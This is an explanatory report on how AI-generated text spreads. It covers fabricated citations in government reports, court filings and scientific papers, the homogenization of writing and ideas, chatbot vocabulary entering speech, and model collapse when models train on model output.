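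The researchers had Claude check 200 of the collected documents for errors. Some contained little more than a link to a PDF, so the researchers searched the whole collection for similar pages and replaced 28 with the PDF's text. The check confirmed that they had mostly collected the right documents, but it didn't measure Pangram's accuracy, which has had little independent testing in Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study.

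Atkinson and O'Bryan draw no strong conclusions from the scores alone. AI text in a document may be better evidence about the staff who produced it than about senior policymakers, and the differences between countries may be due to language or document type. They suggest using the scores to choose sources for closer study, such as through interviews or purchasing records.

### From a chatbot's output to a published report

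Neither study tested whether the AI text was accurate. Invented citations are easier to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. A model asked for evidence can produce a reference that looks right, with a real journal, a plausible title and the name of a researcher who works on the subject. If the drafter pastes it in without looking it up, the person who approves the document sees what looks like a normal footnote.

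In May 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, which cited over 500 sources. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of them apparently didn't exist. One, on anxiety in adolescents, listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Keyes studies mental health but hadn't written that paper.

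*How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) cites a Washington Post finding that some of the report's links contained "oaicite", a known leftover from ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore probably supplied or handled some of the references, though not necessarily the claims. CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies* reports that Kennedy refused to say who had written the report. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the administration replaced the references.

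The report's claim that 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms survived the corrections because a real source gave 21%. The original also said that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed, but the new version dropped those figures and said only that there was evidence of overprescription. It also weakened a claim about antidepressant advertising to teenagers and based it on data from 1994 to 2001. Officials planned to use the report for policy recommendations later that year, but these accounts don't link any recommendation to an invented study.

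In Australia, one of the intermediaries was the consulting firm Deloitte. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired it, for about A$440,000, to review the automated system that penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. DEWR published the review in 2025. The welfare organization ACOSS used the review's findings to demand an end to the system in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*. Brookes based a news story, *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*, on the review's international comparison.

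Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, then alerted the media to errors in the review, including references to nonexistent papers. The review also attributed two sentences to a judge in an earlier welfare case. A journalist points out in an email released by DEWR (2025) that the quotation doesn't appear in the court's orders and that the review misspelled the judge's name.

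The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and disclosed the use of GPT-4o, according to Tadros and Karp (2025), *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and admitted that staff hadn't followed its review and oversight processes. It refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the price, according to CFO Dive. The department replaced the review again in February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

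ACOSS and Brookes repeated the review's findings, which may be right even where the footnotes were wrong. But the department had warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the review's credibility. That could hurt welfare recipients, because the review had criticized automatic penalties and payment suspensions for lacking sufficient safeguards.

### A court order that cited invented cases

In many American courts, a judge may ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, which the judge then signs. The Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed such an order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she hadn't received proper notice of the case. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. According to the order, her former husband's lawyer had prepared it.

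The appeals court threw out the order, fined the lawyer $2,500 and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the woman's request under real law. It suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the invented cases got into the order.

Someone usually notices invented citations before the judge rules. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The judge fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

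Invented cases can also come from AI answers to internet searches. The guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case, apparently from such an answer.

### How many court filings contain invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, keeps the best-known database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*) to 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

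With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The database therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. It also covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to get. A fake is probably more likely to go unnoticed when the other side has no lawyer and no subscription to a legal database, so the count may miss many of the cases where the recipient was least able to respond.

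Counts of British cases also depend on the criteria. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 British cases by October, including suspected ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

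The number of new cases in Charlotin's database has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) are less optimistic in *Who Checks the Citations?*, which uses data up to late 2025. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones that take longer to check.

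Both findings could be right, since the models people used in 2026 may have improved on GPT-5.1. But recent cases take time to find, and judges may comment less on a problem they now see often. The number of cases in the database may therefore have fallen more than the actual number of invented citations.

### Invented references in science

Large databases list most scientific papers, so researchers can search for all invented references instead of waiting for someone to complain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over the failure rate before chatbots, much as Kobak and colleagues did with excess words.

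By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 0.27% in published biomedical papers and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Projecting to the end of the year gives about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across the four collections studied. Most were spread over many papers, with only a few in each.

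An audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports 4,046 among 97.1 million references from 2023 to early 2026, or 0.004%. However, the audit left out references without an identifier from the PubMed database, according to Practical Neurology. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so this probably explains much of the gap. The audit still shows a steep rise, from one paper in 2,828 with an invented reference in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. It couldn't determine the cause, and businesses that sell fraudulent papers may account for some of the increase.

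Poor methods can also exaggerate how many references are invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) estimated that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. Extracting the references from the papers' source files instead lowered the figure to 0.14%. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that most suspicious references in computing education papers were to real works but had incorrect details. Still, 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference had at least one invented reference.

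Invented references can become harder to recognize as they spread. Zhao and colleagues found that 85% of the invented references in a sample of biology preprints remained in the journal versions. Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because papers cite them, so a quick search may seem to confirm that they exist. The *Lancet* researchers warn that such references could influence medical guidelines, but their audit doesn't show whether any patient's treatment changed.

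### Harm and help

The decision in the Georgia divorce relied partly on invented cases. Corrections to the American health report changed some claims and left others almost intact. For the British and Swedish texts, nobody knows whether a model changed what a politician proposed or only how it was worded.

Bot Mutiny describes an English criminal case in which a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The statement was therefore written to move the judge instead of simply recording the mother's account. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a statement this way, but it dismissed the offender's challenge to the four-year sentence.

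People who can't afford a lawyer may gain the most from AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a study by Shah and Levy, which found that chatbots had measurably changed how often people represent themselves in American federal courts. That finding doesn't show whether more of these people win cases they deserve to win. Charlotin's database can't show this either, because it contains only failures and leaves out clear, accurate filings written with a chatbot.

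These users are also the least able to spot a mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training may describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a common misconception, which the model then doesn't correct. The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measured difference in error rates. The opposing party, court clerks and judges spend time checking citations that the filer didn't.

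Officials short of time may also benefit. But the studies of parliaments and agencies didn't measure the time saved or the quality of the result, so they can't show whether the public got better documents or faster decisions.

### Do the safeguards work?

Little evidence supports disclosure rules. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures in either parliament, and Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only in the corrected review. Readers also can't tell from a label which of several hundred footnotes to check.

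Citation checks look for errors, whether a person or a chatbot made them. Hicks describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compare citations with real court records. Liu and colleagues tested a checker in which GPT-5 could search legal databases. It found 84% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Its overall score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. That share would probably be lower in most real filings, where errors are rarer than in the test.

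Checking that a case exists is much easier than checking that it supports an argument. Even commercial research tools that search real legal documents gave false information on 17% to 33% of questions in a test cited by *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references pass moderation at the scientific preprint server arXiv, which doesn't routinely check reference lists. ArXiv has since introduced sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder. The *Lancet* researchers want journals to check references automatically before peer review.

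Courts mostly rely on the person who signs a filing to check its citations. Texas has proposed treating a signature as a statement that the citations and quotations aren't fabricated, and California's bar association has proposed a duty for lawyers to verify them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes another court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist. Liu and colleagues found that invented citations kept increasing through 2025 despite heavier sanctions. The decline in 2026 began while some of the new rules were still proposals, so it provides little evidence about whether they work.

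A threat of sanctions also can't deter people who don't know that chatbots invent cases. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend guidance for people without lawyers, along with better public access to legal records. An automatic check can help even when the signer is careless or uninformed. Such a check on the Georgia court's draft order would probably have found both invented cases before the judge signed it.

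## Whether writing, ideas and speech are becoming more alike

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of texts or ideas across many people, and chatbots could cause it. Checking a single document can reveal an invented court case, but it can't reveal homogenization, which can happen even while the average text gets better. Suppose a town asks its residents what to build on an empty lot, and many of them consult a chatbot first. Every proposal may be sensible and well written, yet the council may have fewer ideas to choose from than it would have had otherwise.

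### Counting ideas and comparing texts

One measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen people offer the same idea. If the residents have ten ideas and each is equally common, the chance is the sum of the squared shares:

10 × 0.1² = 0.10

Now suppose half the residents propose a community garden and five other ideas get a tenth each:

0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30

Dividing 1 by this chance gives the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would produce the same chance of a match. It falls from 10 to about 3, although the residents still propose six different ideas. Another formula, based on entropy, gives more weight to rare ideas and gives about 4.5 instead of 3, so effective numbers from different studies may not be comparable.

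To count ideas, researchers have to decide whether a garden with a playground is the same idea as a garden. Many avoid this by converting the texts to embeddings and averaging the similarity of all pairs. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for texts with nothing in common. A computer can calculate this for thousands of texts, but the score also depends on topic, length and style. Two proposals for the same lot will score fairly high even if one is for a garden and the other for a parking garage.

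### Experiments with writers

Early experiments suggested that a model can improve each person's work while making the group's work more alike. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), Doshi and Hauser found that writers with access to a model's ideas produced better stories, but the stories were more alike. The same review describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which argumentative essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people's ideas also became more alike when they used a model to generate them, even though each person felt more productive.

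Abdulhai and colleagues cite later work with similar results. Meincke and colleagues found that brainstormed ideas varied less from person to person when people used AI. Agarwal and colleagues (not the Agarwal of the JetBrains survey) studied Indian and American writers and found that AI assistance moved prose toward Western styles. If one group's style becomes the norm, other groups have to change their writing more than that group does.

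In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people in the United States and Britain each write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote alone, while others received comments on their text from a 2026 model, either Claude or ChatGPT. A language model then extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers compared the points from essays on the same question.

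The essays' average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The assistant also raised the essays' quality by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, as judged by another model whose scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

A rise of 0.013 is small. It means the average distance between two points (1 minus their similarity) fell by about 5%, from 0.265 to 0.252. But people had only about five minutes per essay and wrote their own text, with the assistant mostly offering suggestions. A chatbot has much more influence when someone asks it for a finished essay.

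### What happens when a model edits

In Abdulhai and colleagues' trial using essays on money and happiness, participants who had the chatbot generate much of their text were 69% more likely than those without a chatbot to produce an essay that took no side. They also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Participants who used the chatbot little, or only for information and advice, wrote essays much like those of participants without one.

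However, participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let it write their essays, and might have written neutral ones without it. Comparing everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't would avoid this problem, but would dilute the effect of heavy use.

The same researchers' editing experiment doesn't depend on such choices, because the models and the students revised the same 86 drafts. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31% to 56% and raised the share of adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' revisions usually changed such shares by less than 5%. Removing "I" from an essay often removes the writer's personal experience too, and the models did replace some anecdotes with more general arguments.

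The models also shifted the essays' embeddings in a common direction. This is homogenization only if the embeddings also moved closer together. If every essay moved equally far in the same direction, the essays would remain as different from one another as before.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this more directly. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. They then scored each text's writing complexity and calculated the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread. The variance fell by about half when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, and by 22% when GPT-3.5 rephrased the abstracts. But the variance of the abstracts rose when Llama 3 corrected only their syntax and grammar. All three models are now old, and newer ones may edit differently.

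The researchers concluded that rewriting preserves a text's core content, because 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to the original. But a few words can reverse a claim while leaving most of the text intact, as in the grammar edit to the student's essay about self-driving cars, so the high similarity scores are compatible with the finding that edits change meaning.

Rewriting also removed clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, personality and political affiliation from people's original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For age group, a score that accounts for two kinds of error fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. The classifiers also became more likely to label writers as older, male or Democratic. Some of the decline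 may have occurred because the classifiers were trained only on original text, and training them on rewritten text might recover part of the lost information.

Losing these clues can protect people from discrimination or surveillance. But psychologists also look for signs of depression in people's language, and edited messages could make those signs harder to find. Human readers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues also lost information about writers, because AI made hesitant and confident writers seem more alike.

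Peer reviews show how a shared tool can affect decisions. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews for the AI conference ICLR, choosing papers that had one human review and one that a detector classed as AI-generated. On average, the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher. They focused less on a paper's clarity and relevance and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it on a larger scale. Because both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, differences between papers can't explain the gap, although reviewers who rely on AI may also be more lenient. Conferences ask for several reviews partly because reviewers notice different things, and they lose some of that benefit if the reviewers all use similar models.

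### What archives of published writing show

Experiments can show that a model narrows people's writing, but not whether writing in general has become less varied. To find out, Sourati and colleagues tracked about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. The variance in writing complexity fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release.

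It is less clear how much of this ChatGPT caused. In the abstracts, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT's release, and afterward it fell nearly three times as fast. At Patch, the variance dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, probably before many local writers had adopted it, so something else may have changed at the site.

The researchers also tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict a month's variance better than past variance alone. It did for the abstracts and for Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, which is many for a series of only 83 months. Even a clear result would show only that one change came before the other. A change in who wrote on Reddit during those years could have changed both the AI share and the variance.

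Kosch and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the full text of 14,262 papers presented at CHI, a large conference on how people interact with computers, across 44 conferences from 1982 to 2026. The 2024 papers, submitted in September 2023, were the first that authors could have written using ChatGPT. A standard measure of vocabulary variety was 19% higher in 2024–2026 than in 2021–2023, which the researchers take as evidence against homogenization.

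That measure describes the range of words within one paper. If every author adopted the same larger vocabulary, each paper would score higher while the papers became more alike. A more relevant test is the share of four-word phrases that occur in more than one paper. In samples of 25 papers per year, that share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. Chatbots are a poor explanation for the increase, because it began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared when ChatGPT's use was probably highest.

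The conference's writing style changed a great deal. A classifier using the frequencies of words such as "of", "across" and "while" could rate a random paper from 2024–2026 as more recent than one from 2021–2023 about 86% of the time. The figure was only 58% for a split at 2014, when nothing comparable had happened. Words also became longer and the prose harder to read, but those trends started around 2021 or 2022. The conference itself changed over the same years. It grew rapidly, attracted new authors, turned toward AI as a subject and replaced its page limit with a word limit. Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots accelerated a change already under way.

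The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Amateur storytellers' writing could become more uniform in complexity while researchers at one conference continue to use different phrases. Neither study measured whether the ideas became less varied, which would matter most to the council with the empty lot.

### Do different models give the same answers?

People who use different chatbots may still end up with similar text, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. Between pairs of models, the average similarity of answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. Two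 versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Two businesses with matching slogans may therefore have got them separately from chatbots, without either copying the other.

Whether similarity around 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that, because they share a topic and a format. The current version of the *Artificial Hivemind* paper also describes the comparison with unrelated requests as "not a matched baseline".

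Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using answers from 43 of the original models. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. So answers to the same request were more alike than different ideas usually are, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

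They also disputed the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main groups of answers, one about a river and the other about a weaver. In the data from the 43 models, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. This makes the answers to this request look even less varied than the study reported. But time ranked among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tested, so the example makes the models look more alike than they do on most topics.

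Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid online workers but abandoned the comparison because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided both problems by asking for single words, which either match or don't, and using human answers from long before ChatGPT. He gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In a survey of American students from around 2004, 31% named it first. The chance that two answers are both "oak" is therefore about 90% for models and 10% for people. When simply asked to pick a word, the models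 chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

In 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared, the most common answer made up a larger share of the models' answers than of the people's. Parikh had the full range of human answers for 14 of these categories and gave each model one vote. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the people were students listing as many examples as they could, and only their first answer counted. The students were also a narrow group, since they all came from one country. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models' answers were more varied. A broader human sample would probably give more varied answers in most categories, which would widen the gap.

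One-word answers cover little of what people ask chatbots to do, but they make it easier to study why chatbots give similar answers. Parikh tested several open models at different stages of training. The largest shift toward the common answers came when developers trained the models on examples of good replies. One model never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts before that stage and gave it in 27 of 198 afterward. But even the versions not yet trained for chat usually ranked the most common answer for a category first among the popular candidates. The later training mainly made the models give their top-ranked answer more consistently.

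### Getting the variety back

Asking chatbots for something original can move most people to the same few alternatives. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. These answers were still more varied than those to a plain request for a fruit, which included only four different fruits.

Schaeffer and colleagues had better results with longer instructions, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The proportion of answers that didn't fit any clear idea roughly doubled, so some of the added variety may have been vagueness. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were good.

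Some writers in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues had two assistants with different roles. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. Claude and ChatGPT were randomly assigned to the two roles. These writers' key points had an average similarity of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.735 for people who wrote without AI, and their essays were better.

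This is promising, but the difference from the 0.748 with one assistant could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The experiment also changed the number of assistants, the mix of models and the roles at once. Different models give similar answers, so the roles may have mattered more than using models from two companies. A test with one model in two roles could show whether they did. Writers with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, so many people might choose a single assistant anyway.

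Another option is a model that adapts to each writer. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In the simplest version, everyone uses the same unchanging model, and each writer's style gradually approaches

long-run style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

where λ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer would prefer to use "however" in 2% of sentences and another in 10%, while the model uses it in 6%. If λ is 0.5, the writers end up at 4% and 8%. The gap between them has halved, and it would disappear if λ were 1. A model that learns mainly from the person using it can preserve more of the gap, because it moves toward that writer as the writer moves toward it.

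Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform too much even if they value variety. A researcher who adopts the standard style gets clearer prose and perhaps a better reception from reviewers. Readers and colleagues also lose something when a distinctive voice disappears, but the researcher has little reason to consider their loss. The argument depends on readers valuing distinctive writing, which Thejaswi and colleagues assume and don't measure. They tested the theory only in simulations.

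### Chatbot words in speech

People may also pick up a chatbot's habits from what they read or hear and use them when no chatbot is involved. Speech is a good place to look for this, because speakers usually can't have a model rewrite a sentence before they say it. But words such as "delve" could also become more common in speech because speakers are reading out text that a chatbot wrote, or because the words were already growing more popular.

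Yakura and colleagues addressed both problems in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They studied podcasts, where much of the speech is spontaneous, and repeated the analysis on 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of 20,622 research institutions. They found the same pattern in conversation, which makes reading aloud a less likely explanation than it would be for lectures alone. However, podcast hosts read out prepared introductions and advertisements, and guests may have rehearsed answers drafted with a chatbot.

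To allow for existing trends, the researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not been released. They based the estimate on a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose combined use had followed a similar path before the release. In the academic talks, people said "delve" more often than estimated. The researchers then repeated the procedure for each comparison word, as if the release had affected that word instead. The gap for "delve" stood out enough from theirs that chance would produce one like it only about 1% of the time. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common.

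In *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek looked for the same kind of change in unscripted spoken English and report traces of AI-associated language. Unscripted speech is the most useful kind for this question because speakers are least likely to be reading aloud.

These recordings don't show which speakers used chatbots. Someone who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from a colleague or from an article that a chatbot had edited. Some speakers may have been joking about how often ChatGPT uses the word. Kosch and colleagues checked a similar possibility in written papers by separating out those that mentioned language models, and found that in 2024 "delve" was nearly as common in the remaining papers. To show that the speech of people who avoid chatbots is changing too, researchers would need to record the same speakers over several years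 and ask about their use of AI.

More frequent use of a few words also doesn't show that speech is becoming more alike. If some people start saying "delve" where everyone used to say "look into", variety goes up at first. It falls only if the new word crowds out the alternatives. The change may not last, either. In the conference papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Writers may have learned to delete a notorious word from their drafts, so the decline in papers doesn't show whether people have also stopped saying it.

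### How much sameness matters

A change in style since 2022 isn't necessarily bad, or caused entirely by chatbots. Dictionaries and schools also made language more uniform by reducing the number of ways to spell a word, and few readers would want the old variety back. Kosch and colleagues note that academic writing was also changing as the internet and search engines spread, and that scientific texts had been getting harder to read for more than a century.

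But a chatbot, unlike a spelling rule, can propose what to build on an empty lot and give reasons for the proposal. A search engine can also steer many people toward the same pages, though it usually offers several sources that disagree. Parikh cites a study by Wright and co-authors in which all 27 language models tested gave a narrower range of information than a web search.

Whether sameness is harmful also depends on the kind of text. A tenant benefits if every rent notice states the deadline in the same place and the same words. Emergency instructions and complaint forms are easier to use when they follow a standard pattern. Differences are worth more in brainstorming, fiction or peer review, where people want something the others haven't already offered. A council might do best with proposals that share a format but contain different ideas. An average similarity score can't distinguish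 such proposals from ones that express the same idea in different styles.

The effects of long use are also hard to predict from experiments that last a few minutes, and paid participants have little reason to care whether their essays are original. Over several years, people might learn to ask for less predictable help. They might also stop thinking of their own ideas first, which would make the effect larger than short experiments suggest.

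The models will change as well. Parikh found that newer versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen tended to give more common answers than older ones, while some recent Claude models moved the other way. When he compared models of similar size, the trend across all the major companies was no longer clear. The text that future models learn from may also affect how varied their answers are.

A longer trial could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could give a chatbot to half of a large group of writers for a year and ask everyone for ideas before, during and after that year. If the chatbot group's ideas became more alike only while they had access, the writers would mainly be passing on the model's suggestions. If their ideas remained more alike after they lost access, the writers would have picked up some habits from it.

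## Model text as training data for later models

Language model developers take much of their training text from the public web, where chatbot text is now common. A later model can therefore learn from an earlier model's text and repeat that model's phrases and mistakes to people who never used it.

### From a web page to a training corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how developers gathered and filtered the training text for one language model. Most of the text for the first stage of training came from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dated 2013 to late 2024. The developers extracted 252.6 billion documents and filtered them by web address, language and simple signs of poor quality, such as too many capitalized words. A fluent page that gives tenants the wrong deadline would probably pass these filters.

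The filters that select web pages for training data sometimes let even nonsense through. Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes, which traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and that one of them ended up in FineWeb, a public training corpus. That page contained the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", but FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters, about 3% of the maze's pages got through, and a chatbot's coherent answer should pass far more often than that.

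Developers also train on model text deliberately. They may have a model rewrite web pages, write practice problems, or, in what is called distillation, answer questions for a smaller model to imitate. They can check the answers, and they know which model wrote the text and how much of it they used, which they usually don't know for model text from a crawl. Some cases fall in between, such as when a developer pays people to write examples and the workers secretly use ChatGPT.

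### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when each model learns from its predecessor's output, the models first lose rare content. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They call this process model collapse. Its main cause is that any finite sample leaves out some rare things, so the next model can't learn them. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors.

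A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how this works. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that curve and so on. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Those distances are slightly too small on average, because the mean lies in the middle of these particular numbers and not exactly at the center of the curve that produced them. With 100 numbers, the shortfall is 1%, so

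expected variance after k generations = (1 − 1/100)ᵏ

On average, this leaves 99% of the original variance after one generation, 90% after ten and 37% after 100. Most chains lose more, because a few with unusually high variance raise the average. A typical chain has about 13% left after 100 generations.

Statisticians can correct the 1% shortfall by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Random errors accumulate from one generation to the next, and a typical chain has only about 36% of its original variance left after 100 generations.

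Collapse can be very slow, though. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37%. For a word that occurs c times in the original corpus, they found that the chance of surviving k generations is at least

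1 − e^(−c/k)

Over 100 generations, a word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, but the formula guarantees only about a 10% chance for a word that occurs ten times. Rare names and unusual facts are therefore much more likely to be lost than common expressions. These results assume that each model fits its data almost perfectly, so real models could lose information faster.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. The models' predictions of real text got worse over the generations. The decline was slight when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round. The researchers generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which itself reduces variety. Chatbots normally draw tokens at random instead, so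 the experiment may exaggerate the effect.

### Adding new data to the old

Old web pages stay online when a new model comes out, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested both replacing the training data in each round with new model text and adding that text to the existing data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models' error on stories held back for testing rose from round to round when the researchers replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. The larger corpus explained only part of this difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced everything with an equally large corpus of model text.

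The bell curve shows why adding data helps. If each generation's 100 numbers go into a growing pool, the expected variance falls by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and about 0.11% in the third. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6%, however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit on the error of linear models, a simple kind of statistical model. If new data replaces the old in these models, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

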